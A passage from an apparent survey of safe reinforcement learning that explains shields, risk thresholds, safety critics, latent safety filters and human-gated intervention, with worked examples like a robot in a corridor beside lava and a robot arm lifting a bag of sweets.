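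A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of allowed actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. A list leaves the agent free to pick the best allowed action, but the learning algorithm has to be able to limit its choices to the list, which versions of several common algorithms can do.

Correcting the choice afterwards works with any algorithm and matches the gate equation given earlier, but the agent can learn something false if it proposes "left", the shield executes "right", and the agent credits the reward to "left". *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends crediting the reward to the action that actually ran. The replacement can be a fixed action such as braking, the allowed action with the lowest risk, or the allowed action with the highest Q-value.

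The same article tests a worst-case shield on a delivery drone that shares its airspace with a second drone. In the model, the second drone is trying to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed during training, and it learned the task much faster than an unshielded agent because it didn't have to learn to avoid the other drone. The unshielded agent eventually earned about as much reward.

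Worst-case reasoning stops being useful when every action carries some danger. A robot on a slippery floor may have no action that rules out a fall, and a shield that permits only such actions would then block everything. The usual solution is to accept a small probability of failure.

### A corridor beside lava

For example, a robot might be in a corridor two rows wide, with a wall along one side and lava along the other. "Forward" moves it one cell towards the exit. In the lava-side row, it can also choose "away", which moves it to the wall-side row. Every action has a 0.1 chance of a slip, which leaves the robot one row closer to the lava than where it started. If it slips while going forward, it still advances one cell.

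The risk of an action is the chance of ending up in the lava if the robot takes that action now and is as careful as possible afterwards:

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) · m(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest risk of any action available there. The value of m is 1 in the lava and 0 at the exit.

The calculation starts at the exit. One cell away, in the lava-side row, going forward has a risk of 0.1. In the wall-side row the risk is 0, because even a slip carries the robot out. Two cells away, going forward along the wall has a risk of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, since the robot has to slip twice. Beside the lava, the two actions now differ:

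forward: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19

away: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

| Cells from exit | Lava side, forward | Lava side, away | Wall side, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.190 | 0.109 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.198 | 0.118 | 0.020 |

With a threshold of 0.15, the shield blocks "forward" in the lava-side row until the last cell and allows everything else. With a threshold of 0.05, it finds no action in the lava-side row acceptable. In that case, the shields of Pranger and Könighofer fall back on the lowest-risk action, which here is stepping away. With a threshold of 0, the shield would allow only the last step along the wall.

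Pranger and Könighofer tested a larger version, a grid with slippery tiles beside lava and the same 0.1 chance of slipping. Shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 kept the agent at a distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and fell into the lava only a few times. Without a shield, the agent also learned to earn a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training despite being penalized each time.

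### Why small risks add up

If the threshold in the corridor rises to 0.2, every action in the table passes. Suppose the robot starts three cells from the exit on the lava side and goes forward three times. Its chance of falling in is 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, well above the threshold. Each step passed because the calculation assumed that the robot would act carefully afterward, but it kept going forward beside the lava.

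*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges this problem but accepts it on the grounds that the alternative is hard to compute and restricts an agent because of past risks, even ones that turned out fine. That is a fair choice if the threshold is meant to limit the risk of each decision. However, the threshold does not limit the risk of the whole trip, which most people would expect it to do.

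To limit the risk of the whole trip, the shield has to consider how the robot reached its current state, as well as the state and the proposed action. Suppose the limit of 0.2 applies to the trip from that same starting point, and the robot is now on the lava side, two cells from the exit. If it got there by going straight forward, the shield must block another "forward", because always going forward carries a total risk of 0.271. If the robot first stepped away and then slipped back, the shield can allow "forward", because a robot that behaves this way rarely ends up in that cell and has a total risk of only 0.125.

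Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, make this point with a similar three-state example. One of their shields keeps a running total of the avoidable risk that the agent has taken:

risk taken = Σ (chance of the path so far) × (risk of the action − lowest risk available)

The shield blocks any action that would raise this total above the limit minus the lowest achievable risk at the start. In the corridor, that threshold is 0.2 − 0.118 = 0.082. The first "forward" adds 0.080. The second would add 0.9 × (0.190 − 0.109) = 0.073, so the shield blocks it. For the robot that stepped away and slipped back, the same action adds only 0.09 × 0.081 = 0.007.

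Memory doesn't fully solve the problem. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield for a probabilistic limit can guarantee both that every agent stays within the limit and that every agent already within it can act freely. For example, suppose a coin toss sends the agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe door and a door into lava, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the lava door in only one of the rooms has a risk of 0.5, which is within the limit. To let both kinds of one-room agent act freely, the shield must allow the lava door in both rooms. But then an agent that takes the lava door in either room dies every time. The shield can't identify this agent, because the agent enters only one room per run.

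The running total doesn't help here because it is calculated on the assumption that the agent would have been careful in the other room. Heck and colleagues call a shield based on this assumption optimistic. A pessimistic shield, based on the worst case in the other room, is safe, but in their experiments it allowed hardly more than a shield that tolerates no risk.

A third solution is to decide in advance which risks to allow, for example the lava door in room 1 but not the one in room 2. Heck and colleagues build such shields from a log of an agent's past choices. They add one choice at a time and keep it only if even the worst agent the shield would then allow stays within the limit. The shield can also grow while the agent is running, but only between episodes. If it changed mid-episode, it could allow the lava door in whichever room the agent entered, and the total risk would again be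 1.

They compared these shields on several small tasks, using a greedy agent that ignores safety. The table lists the probability of reaching a bad state, followed by the share of the agent's actions that the shield allowed. The memoryless shield blocks an action only if the action raises the lowest achievable risk by more than a set amount.

| Task | Limit | No shield | Zero-risk shield | Memoryless shield | Shield built from a log |
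|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 5% | 47.9% | 0% (77% allowed) | 47.9% (100%) | 5.0% (85%) |
| Drone delivery | 20% | 24.0% | 0% (21%) | 24.0% (100%) | 20.0% (66%) |
| Larger drone delivery | 20% | 91.2% | 0% (16%) | 13.9% (92%) | 20.0% (74%) |

In the first two tasks, the memoryless shield never intervened, because no single action added enough risk to trigger it. On the larger drone task, it led to less risk and blocked fewer actions than the shield built from a log. Memoryless shields can work well in practice but are not guaranteed to. The shields built from logs stayed within the limit every time, although they often needed around 40,000 construction steps to become nearly as permissive as they would get.

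Another approach, used in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), gives the agent a risk budget. With each action, the agent also assigns a budget to each possible next state, and the average can't exceed its current budget. In the two-room example, it starts with a budget of 0.5, so it can assign 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, or the reverse, but not 1 to both. This gets around the impossibility result because the agent commits to an assignment before the coin toss, which gives the shield information about the room the agent doesn't enter. However, the method enlarges the set of states and actions, which may slow down learning.

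### When the probabilities come from data

These calculations use the exact chance of a slip, which in practice somebody has to estimate. The obvious method is to try each action many times and use the observed frequency. But with only ten tries, there is a 35% chance of seeing no slips (0.9¹⁰ = 0.35). The shield would then calculate that every action in the corridor is perfectly safe and block nothing.

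Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace the single estimate with a range. If the robot slips 10 times in 100 tries, a standard 95% confidence interval for the slip chance runs from about 0.05 to 0.18. The shield then assumes the worst value in the range. At 0.18, even the safest action on the lava side breaks a limit of 0.15, so the shield has nothing to allow there. With 1,000 slips in 10,000 tries, the interval narrows to between 0.094 and 0.106. The lowest risk three cells from the exit is then at most 0.126, and the shield works again. (The intervals in the paper are somewhat wider, because all of them have to be right at the same time.)

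They combined these ranges with a risk budget and proved that, if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every agent that follows the shield stays within the limit. They tested the method on variants of three environments, with between 10 and 20,000 samples of each action in each state:

- In Media Streaming, the agent tries to keep a data buffer from running empty while limiting its use of the fast download option. The basic version has 1,040 states.
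- In Colour Bomb Gridworld, the agent crosses a 15 × 15 grid containing bombs and slips 10% of the time. One version allows it to touch a bomb if it reaches a medic within ten steps and stays there for another step.
- In Pacman, the agent collects coins while avoiding a ghost. The coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, but they don't affect safety, so the shield ignores them and needs only 4,624 states.

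The shields with ranges met the safety requirement throughout. Shields built on single estimates often violated the requirement when there were few or a moderate number of samples, even though their agents frequently earned high rewards. With very few samples, the ranges in the slippery version of Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more samples, the rewards approached those of an agent whose shield used the true probabilities.

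The tests alone would be weak evidence for safety, because each evaluation had only 15 episodes. An agent with a 10% chance of failing in each episode would complete all 15 without failing about one time in five. The proof is much stronger evidence, but at 20,000 samples for each pair of state and action, the bomb grid, with 225 states and five actions, would require 22.5 million samples. The method also assumes a simulator that can try any action in any state. Collecting the same data with a real robot would mean pushing it towards the lava thousands of times.

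*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) does not use such a simulator. Its method assumes that the designer knows which outcomes each action can have, but not how likely they are. The system estimates the probabilities from the agent's experience and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first almost every action looks dangerous, so the shield mostly falls back on the least risky ones. As the estimates improve, it allows more actions.

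A cautious shield can prevent this improvement. If it blocks an action because the risk is unknown, the agent never tries the action and nobody learns how risky it is. Suppose the risk is somewhere between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%. A cautious shield assumes 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one assumes 10% and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues kept the cautious shield as their default but let the agent ignore it on the 5% of steps where the agent picks an action at random, so the shield can't guarantee safety during training.

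The experiments ran each configuration 100 times on five small environments and measured how often the final policy produced an unsafe episode. On a task with a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, the rate was 40.1% without a shield and 0.0% with the adaptive shield. On a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the adaptive shield reduced the rate from 99.2% to about 4%, but the average reward also fell, from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities had a similar rate of unsafe episodes (4.5%) and an average reward of 19.9, so much of the loss came from not knowing the probabilities.

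The adaptive shield did worse on a task where an aircraft has to avoid another one. Its threshold was 5%, but 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. Updating the shield every 250 episodes raised the unsafe share to 12.9%, while updating it every 2,000 lowered it to 7.0%. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent tends to find a mediocre route early. It then has plenty of data about that route, which makes the route look safer than the alternatives, so the cautious shield keeps the agent on it. Caution about unfamiliar actions can therefore make an agent less safe when the familiar actions are more dangerous.

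### Who supplies the model and the requirement

The main objection to shields is that they need a model and a requirement, which nobody can provide for many tasks. A shield can keep an agent out of every state marked "collision", but *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can't ensure that a vision system recognises the object in front of it. If the model wrongly marks a state as harmless, the shield will let the agent enter it. Shields are also limited by the size of the model. Some can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more, and Pranger and Könighofer's software is currently limited to small models.

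People don't have to specify the whole model by hand. Robust and adaptive shields learn the probabilities, and the method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can also learn which outcomes are possible. Data alone can't rule out an outcome, since one that never occurred in 10,000 tries might still occur on the next. The method therefore assumes that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. If that minimum is 1% and the outcomes seen so far must have a combined probability above 99%, no other outcome is possible.

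Other methods need different starting information. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) handles continuous movement, where there are infinitely many states, but it needs a suitable set of features and an initial safe region to be supplied. *ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a known model, and its guarantees are approximate.

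The requirement can also be learned partly from data. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker learned from examples what a person considered catastrophic, and a similar classifier could mark the unsafe states from which a shield works backwards. Heck and colleagues mention a method that trains a network to separate safe actions from unsafe ones. Latent safety filters learn what is dangerous from a network's compressed description of camera images. In each case, any guarantee covers only what the network marks as unsafe, and the network may miss some dangers.

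Even a requirement written by hand can be wrong in ways that are easy to miss. In the task with two roads, each road is 100 steps long, and the shield looks 100 steps ahead by default. When Brorholt and colleagues shortened this to 75 steps but kept the rule against entering unsafe states, the agent took the dangerous road and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield.

The strength of the guarantee depends on which parts are learned. If the model is correct and the shield enforces a worst-case requirement, the agent never breaks the rule. If the model is probabilistic and correct, and the shield accounts for the whole trip, the risk stays below the limit. If the model uses ranges estimated from data, the risk limit holds only with a certain confidence, such as 95%. If it uses single estimates, there is no such guarantee. Shields that keep learning during use are harder to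 assess. Hashimoto and colleagues note that their proof applies to a safe region chosen in advance, and does not automatically apply when the same data are used both to find the region and to keep updating it.

The confidence level and the risk limit also combine. If there is a 5% chance that the ranges are wrong, and a 5% limit on risk when they are right, the chance of failure in a given episode could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or nearly 10%. A failure when the ranges are right is bad luck in one episode, but a model that underestimates the danger does so in every episode until someone corrects it.

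## Gates that learn from what actions lead to

An action is dangerous because of what it leads to, so a gate can learn about danger directly from outcomes. People usually discover that a model underestimates a danger in the same way, by seeing what goes wrong. A supervisor's decision to step in and the output of a hand-made model are both predictions, and either can be wrong. A record that the arm lifted the bag by its closed end and the sweets fell out is an observation. With enough such records, a gate can learn which actions end badly, including some that would have looked harmless to a supervisor.

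Many everyday accidents are also very hard to model. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. A shield for this task would need equations for how the arm, the soft bag, the sweets and the table affect one another, and the cameras can't show where the sweets are inside the bag. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether sweets have spilled onto the table.

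Someone still has to decide which outcomes count as failures. In the Skittles experiment, people labeled the images by hand, but they only had to judge what had already happened, which is much easier than judging a movement before it is finished.

### The safety critic

A safety critic learns its estimates from recorded states, actions and failures. Let c be 1 if the current state is a failure and 0 if it is not. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the risk of an action as

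Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[Q_risk(s′, a′)]

The equation defines risk recursively, in terms of the risk one step later. If the state is already a failure, the second term vanishes and the risk is 1. Otherwise, the risk is the average risk at the next step, multiplied by a discount factor γ_risk. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's output for that state and action closer to the right-hand side. At first, only the steps just before a failure get high values, but over many updates these values spread back to the steps that led there.

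The discount lowers Q_risk for distant dangers. With γ_risk at 0.8, a crash that is certain to happen in ten steps has a Q_risk of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. A gate with a threshold of 0.2 would not fire until the crash was seven steps away, which is too late for a car that needs ten steps to brake. A discount closer to 1 gives an earlier warning, but the critic then has to learn about events further in the future.

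The critic also estimates a slightly different risk from a shield. In the corridor beside lava, the shield gave "forward" a risk of 0.198 three cells from the exit, calculated as if the robot would be careful afterwards. The critic's estimate averages over the actions the system actually takes next. For a robot that always goes forward, and with no discount, it would settle on 0.271, the true risk of the trip. However, the critic's estimates go out of date whenever the agent's behaviour changes.

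### A risk threshold and a recovery policy

Earlier methods often trained one policy both to do the task and to stay safe, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward after each failure. Recovery RL trains a task policy to maximize reward without accounting for danger, and a separate recovery policy to minimize Q_risk. If the task policy proposes an action with a Q_risk above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.

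The critic and the recovery policy start learning from recorded failures before the task policy takes its first step. For the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues produced the failures by placing the agent in various spots and steering it into the nearest obstacle.

The Recovery RL paper scores each method by its number of successes per failure during training. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method's. On a real surgical robot that had to move past obstacles using camera images, it was three times as high. The gain came mostly from fewer failures, since the other methods often completed the task about as many times.

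Recovery RL has no formal guarantee. It keeps the agent safe if the critic is accurate and the recovery policy reduces the risk. The experiments suggest that the recovery policy was often the weaker part, because in most tasks it was already in control when a failure happened. Either the gate had fired too late or the recovery policy couldn't escape the danger. In a task that involved pulling a block out from among others without toppling them, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that didn't. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the gate could call a human supervisor instead when a good recovery policy is hard to learn.

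Recovery RL credits the reward to the action that the task policy proposed, as though the gate were part of the environment. This goes against the advice for shields, which was to credit the action that actually ran. Without Recovery RL's relabeling, the agent rarely completed the task.

### Comparing an action with the fallback

A fixed risk threshold works badly when every option is dangerous. Suppose a car is skidding, the agent's steering has a 60% risk of a crash, and the fallback, braking, has a 62% risk. A gate with a 20% threshold would replace the agent's action with a worse one. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, avoid this with a method called SAILR, which overrides the agent only if

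Q̄(s, a) − Q̄(s, fallback's action) > η

Q̄ is the estimated risk if the fallback takes over after that one action, and η is a margin. In the skid, the difference is −2 percentage points, so the agent keeps control. The rule can also be stricter than a threshold. If the agent's action on a clear road has a 15% risk and braking has none, a 20% threshold allows the action, but SAILR with a 5-point margin blocks it.

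Because the rule compares each action with the fallback, Wagener and colleagues can prove a limit on the total risk:

risk with the gate ≤ estimated risk of the fallback from the start + (σ + η) / (1 − γ)

Here σ measures how far the estimates can understate the risk from one step to the next. If they never understate it and the margin is zero, the gated agent is at least as safe as the fallback alone. With a discount of 0.99, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies any margin by 100. A margin of 0.0001 adds at most one percentage point of risk, while a margin of 0.01 could add 100 points, so the guarantee would not limit the risk at all. Small allowances add up, as they do with the shields that check each step separately. The guarantee also depends on the fallback being safe from the starting position.

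SAILR's second guarantee covers the agent after training, when the gate is gone. During training, the learning algorithm treats each override as the end of the episode and gives the agent a reward of −1. An agent that becomes good at this modified task is nearly as safe without the gate as with it. This holds only if every state with a blocked action also has an allowed one, since otherwise the agent cannot learn to avoid being overridden there.

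Wagener and colleagues trained a simulated running robot that had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. SAILR had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the methods they compared it with. With one version of the gate, a rule of thumb based on the predicted height, the robot had no violations during training. But the agent trained with that gate was consistently unsafe once it acted without the gate, probably because the rule left some states with no allowed action.

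### Latent safety filters

A latent safety filter works backwards from failures, as a shield does, but learns its model from recordings. An encoder compresses the camera images into a latent z. A learned dynamics model predicts the next latent z′ from z and an action. The two together make up a world model. A failure classifier then gives each latent a score ℓ(z), which is positive for a safe state and negative for a failure. The safety value of an action is

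Q(z, a) = min{ℓ(z), max Q(z′, a′)}

High values are good here, unlike in Q_risk. The maximum assumes the robot will choose the safest action available at each later step. The minimum is the value at the worst moment of the whole future, so a later success can't make up for a spill, as it could in an ordinary return, which adds rewards together.

Suppose the current image scores 0.6 and the three actions available at the next step lead to futures whose worst scores are −0.5, −0.2 and 0.3. The highest of these is 0.3, which is below 0.6, so Q is 0.3 and the robot can still avoid failure. Without the third action, Q would be −0.2 and failure would be unavoidable.

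Latents have too many dimensions for an exact calculation, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate the safety value. The network learned by trying actions inside the world model, not on the robot. They added a discount to make training stable. In use, the filter predicts the result of the agent's proposed action. If the safety value is at or below a small positive threshold, the filter switches to a fallback trained to choose the safest action.

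In one simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not to topple them. In a recording where the red blocks fell, the classifier signalled a failure only at step 28, when they were down. The safety value turned negative at step 14, when they had just begun to tip.

Nakamura and colleagues compared the filter with a safety critic that used the same world model and classifier. Each version had 50 attempts.

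| Gate | Lifted the block safely | Toppled a red block | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Safety critic, threshold 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The filter failed 10 times, or one time in five. The stricter critic was almost as safe, with 11 failures, but it usually stopped the arm from doing the task.

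In 15 runs with the real bag of Skittles, the filter cut the number of spills by 63.6%, from 11 to 4, for an arm that had learned a bad way of lifting. All but one of the remaining spills lost less than 5% of the sweets. The filter did not change the performance of a well-trained arm. When a person steered the arm by remote control, the filter blocked a sharp upward pull on the bag's closed end but allowed a lift from the open end.

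The filter's accuracy depends on the accuracy of its world model. When Nakamura and colleagues trained a world model for a simulated car on recordings with no right turns, the filter raised false alarms, marking states as unsafe if the only escape was to the right. The filter can also miss a real danger if the world model wrongly predicts a harmless result.

### What later versions added

A filter with a fixed classifier can prevent only the failures that its designers chose. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a picture of the unwanted result while the robot is in use. The filter treats a state as a failure if its latent representation is similar enough to that of the picture. A robot that clears a table can then keep objects out of an area in one task and collect them there in the next. Agrawal and colleagues set the similarity threshold using pairs of examples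 that a person has marked as alike, which guarantees that comparing scores with the threshold will detect a chosen share of failures. The guarantee does not cover the safety value that the network learns from those scores.

Switching to a fallback can also prevent an accident without getting the task done. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, ran 60 trials of each method with the Skittles bag. With no gate, the arm succeeded in 38% of trials and spilled in 62%. With a switching filter, the arm never spilled, but it stalled in 62% of trials and still succeeded in only 38%. The paper's own filter searches for the action closest to the agent's proposal that keeps the safety value above a set fraction of the best available one. With that filter, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials and never spilled.

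A small correction like this is possible only if the safety value falls gradually as danger approaches. An ordinary classifier jumps from "safe" to "failure", so almost every action looks equally good until the last moment. The new version penalises steep changes in the score during training, which requires no extra labels. Its critic also learns from both the task policy's actions and the fallback's. A critic trained only on the fallback's cautious movements gave poor estimates for actions that made progress on the task, and the arm spilled in 20% of trials in a separate lifting test.

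Errors in the world model are harder to fix, because the filter may have no sign that anything is wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, tested a simulated car with a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. An existing filter looked for disagreement among several prediction networks, but they all made the same wrong prediction, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter compares each predicted latent with the one computed from the next camera image. It then acts on the lowest safety value anywhere near its next prediction:

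V̄(ẑ) = min V(z), over all z within distance q of ẑ

V is the safety value of a latent under the safest available action, and ẑ is the predicted latent. The distance q grows, up to a fixed limit, when recent predictions have been wrong, so the filter becomes more cautious when the world model is unreliable. In the slippery patch, the filter steered the car away in time.

Cao and Bansal also replayed recorded movements on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the camera images arrived late, their filter saved twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. The method takes about 40 milliseconds per step instead of 18, and it can react to an error only after the error appears. Its statistical guarantee limits how often the prediction error exceeds q, not how often the robot fails.

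*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) instead builds possible disturbances into the world model in advance. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to a walking robot, a Unitree G1 that avoids obstacles using its camera. All these filters can tell two situations apart only if the encoder keeps the difference, a limit that *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) sets out to measure.

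### Gates that respond to a lack of progress

Much of a supervisor's work in robot training has little to do with danger. The arm hovers beside the socket or repeats a useless movement, and someone has to get it going again. *UniIntervene*, which Deng, Gao and colleagues published in June 2026, automates this part of the job. Its gate estimates a value V between 0 and 1 for how close the robot is to completing the task, using a prediction of what the current action will lead to. A single low value doesn't trigger it, because V often dips briefly when the robot makes contact or adjusts its grip. The gate looks for a value that has stopped rising:

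R = (1 − V) × Σ γᵣⁱ (ε − change in V, i steps ago)

Here ε is the progress expected at each step, and γᵣ gives older steps less weight. Suppose V is 0.4, ε is 0.02, γᵣ is 0.9, and V changed by 0, −0.01 and 0 over the last three steps. The shortfalls are 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02, and their weighted sum is 0.063, so R is 0.6 × 0.063, or 0.038. With the same shortfalls at V = 0.95, R is only 0.003, because the task is nearly done. A network learns to predict R, and the gate fires when the prediction is high enough.

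The fallback then searches a memory of earlier interventions for a similar situation, picks the better state that the robot reached afterwards, and steers towards it. On five tasks with a real arm, this method had a success rate of 88%, compared with 81% for the operator-guided HIL-SERL. Each figure comes from 100 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance. The drop of more than half in human control is more convincing. A robot that makes steady progress in a dangerous way would not trigger the gate, so it is not a safety gate in the usual sense.

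UniIntervene learns its rules before training starts and then keeps them fixed, although the agent goes on improving. In October 2026, Lin and colleagues replaced the fixed rules with a scheduler that learns alongside the agent. It chooses between three controllers:

- the agent itself
- a correction that steers the arm back towards a recorded demonstration
- CodePolicy, a structured plan for the task, built from movements such as "reach" and "close the gripper" and from the estimated positions of objects.

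The scheduler learns the value of each choice from the task reward that follows, minus penalties for using help and for taking a long time. A gate that learns this way can get stuck choosing help, because help works better than the agent at first and the agent then gets little practice and no chance to show that it has improved. Lin and colleagues therefore reserve regular periods in which the agent must act without help. The agent passes a period if it advances far enough along the demonstrated path without straying too far from it. The periods get longer after several passes in a row, and shorter if the agent strays or a person has to step in for safety.

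On a task where the arm moved a ring, the agent's share of control rose from 36% to 91% during training, while its success rate without help rose from zero to 88%. The table shows averages over five tasks, with 60 test attempts per task for each method.

| Method | Success rate after training | Human intervention rate |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 83.67% | 54.03% |
| The one-demonstration gate of Liu and colleagues | 73.67% | 14.29% |
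| UniIntervene | 83.67% | 18.84% |
| UniIntervene++ | 89.67% | 0.77% |

The human intervention rate is the share of training steps in which a person controlled the robot. For UniIntervene++, the rate amounts to about 17 seconds of human control in 29 minutes of training on the USB task. HIL-SERL's rate would amount to 15 minutes in a run of the same length. The rate does not measure how long a person spends watching, how many times they take over, or how many steps the automatic helpers control.

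It also leaves out any work needed to prepare CodePolicy for a new task, and CodePolicy was essential. When Lin and colleagues removed it on two tasks, the success rate was zero on both. Without the path correction, the success rates were 50% and 47%. The learned scheduler reached 88% and 85%, but one that picked among the three controllers at random, with fixed probabilities, still reached 75% and 80%. Most of the benefit therefore came from having good help available, and a smaller part from learning when to use it.

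The ring task shows why the kind of help matters. When the gripper closed without catching the ring, the one-demonstration gate returned the arm to the recorded path, and it continued without the ring. CodePolicy instead reopened the gripper and tried again.

### Overriding a person

The same calculation can decide when a machine should override a human. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani et al., 2026) studies a chess assistant that can replace a limited share of a player's moves. The strongest chess engine's move may be a poor replacement, because the person has to play the rest of the game and the move may lead to a position that only an engine can handle.

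Narayanan and colleagues trained a network on 256 million positions from online games. For a player of a given rating, it predicts both the next move and the chance of winning. The benefit of an override is

benefit = Q_human(s, a) − V_human(s)

Both terms assume that the human plays on afterwards. For example, a player may have a 45% chance of winning from a position. The engine's brilliant sacrifice might lower that chance to 40%, while a plain exchange of pieces might raise it to 60%. The benefits are −5 and +15 percentage points, so the assistant should play the exchange.

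An override could never benefit a player who always chose the best available move. A large benefit means that the person tends to play moves that give them a much lower chance of winning than another available move would. The assistant steps in when the benefit exceeds a threshold, which can be raised to keep it within its budget. If it can step in only once and knows how the game will go, it should do so where the benefit is greatest. With several overrides, the formula is approximate because it leaves out the effect of later help.

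In simulated games, this method beat the engine's moves when overrides were rare. It stayed ahead until the assistant was choosing about half the moves for weak players (rated 800), but only about 5% for strong players (rated 2400). Above those rates, the assistant was playing so much of the game that moves chosen to suit a human no longer suited the player making them.

Twenty people then played 600 games from positions where one move had already been chosen for them. Players rated below 2000 won significantly more often after the human-aware move than after the engine's move or a typical human one. Stronger players did equally well with the human-aware move and the engine's. The model predicted an advantage of at least 20 points in all the test positions, so the results don't show how much the method would help in ordinary games. The study also didn't test when to step in, because the researchers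 fixed the moment in advance.

In robotics, too, a fallback may bring the arm to a safe position from which the agent can't continue. Cao and Bansal found that their filter left more tasks unfinished in this way because the agent had never learned to resume after an override.

### Where the failures come from

The main objection to all these methods is that a gate can't learn which actions end badly unless some do. The world model for the Skittles bag used 150 real spills among 1,300 recordings. Cao and Bansal's dustpan experiment used 150 failed throws, and their simulated arm needed 1,286 failures. The Blocker in Pong needed about as many examples as the Skittles filter, but the supervisor had stopped every one before it happened.

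One response is to let the failures happen in simulation. A latent safety filter does most of its learning inside the world model, so the arm can practise on thousands of simulated spills with only 150 real ones. But the world model can predict only the kinds of accident that its recordings cover. A conventional simulator doesn't need recordings, but it does need equations for how sweets and soft bags behave, and the reason for learning from outcomes was that those equations weren't available.

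A gate can also learn from recorded failures, either from earlier tasks or from accidents staged under supervision. On the block-lifting task, Recovery RL did well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of the usual 20,000, and got significantly worse only with fewer than 1,000. Skipping training on this data beforehand hurt performance far more than stopping the critic and recovery policy from learning during the task, so they learned most of what they needed from the staged accidents.

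A gate can also learn from near-misses. In their main experiments, Wagener and colleagues included the distance to the unsafe region in the cost, so the critic could learn from a robot that came close to the limit without crossing it. This works for a height limit, where distance is easy to measure, but is harder for a spill. AnySafe's similarity score is an attempt to learn such a distance from images. The agent learns from SAILR's −1 penalty to avoid overridden actions, but, as with a cautious shield, nobody learns whether those actions were really dangerous.

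These replies work best when failures are easy to stage and easy to see. Spilling a bag of sweets does almost no harm, and 150 spills are enough to train a useful filter. Researchers can't stage 150 collisions with pedestrians. They could use foam dummies instead, but the trained critic would then have to work on people, who, unlike dummies, step back, speed up or change their minds.

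## Keeping the decision to intervene with people

People know what a task is for, so they can judge situations that no data set covers. For example, a person knows that a car must not hit a pedestrian without having to see 150 collisions. People can also notice things that the machine's sensors don't show. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a robot pushes a plug into a socket, and an operator standing nearby can tell when the plug is only partly in, which the robot's base camera may not reveal.

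Another argument for leaving the decision to people is about who should have the authority to make it. Even if a gate made fewer mistakes than a doctor, a patient might reasonably want a doctor to decide on an operation and answer for the result. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a designated supervisor, such as a doctor who oversees AI doctors or a driver who can take over from a robotic vehicle. If nobody can supervise almost without error, they suggest it may be better to avoid the application.

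On this view, a machine may learn from overrides or call for help, but it should not replace the person who decides whether to intervene. In the simplest arrangement, a person watches the whole time.

### Learning from a supervisor who watches throughout

An early method, DAgger, collects a person's corrections in the states that the agent gets into. At each time step, it runs either the person's action or the agent's, chosen at random with weighted odds. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) tried this with a car. The person's share of control started at 85% and fell after every round of training, to 44% in the fifth. A driver whose steering works only 44% of the time feels a lag and tends to overcorrect, which spoils the recorded corrections. Kelly and colleagues suspect this made DAgger unstable in later rounds.

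HG-DAgger (human-gated DAgger) replaces the coin toss with the expert's judgment. The agent drives until the expert sees it entering an unsafe state. The expert then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control, and only these recoveries go into the training data. In tests on a real car weaving between simulated obstacles, the resulting policy never crashed or left the road. DAgger's policy crashed once and left the road once, and behaviour cloning crashed once and left the road six times. These counts are too small to rank the methods.

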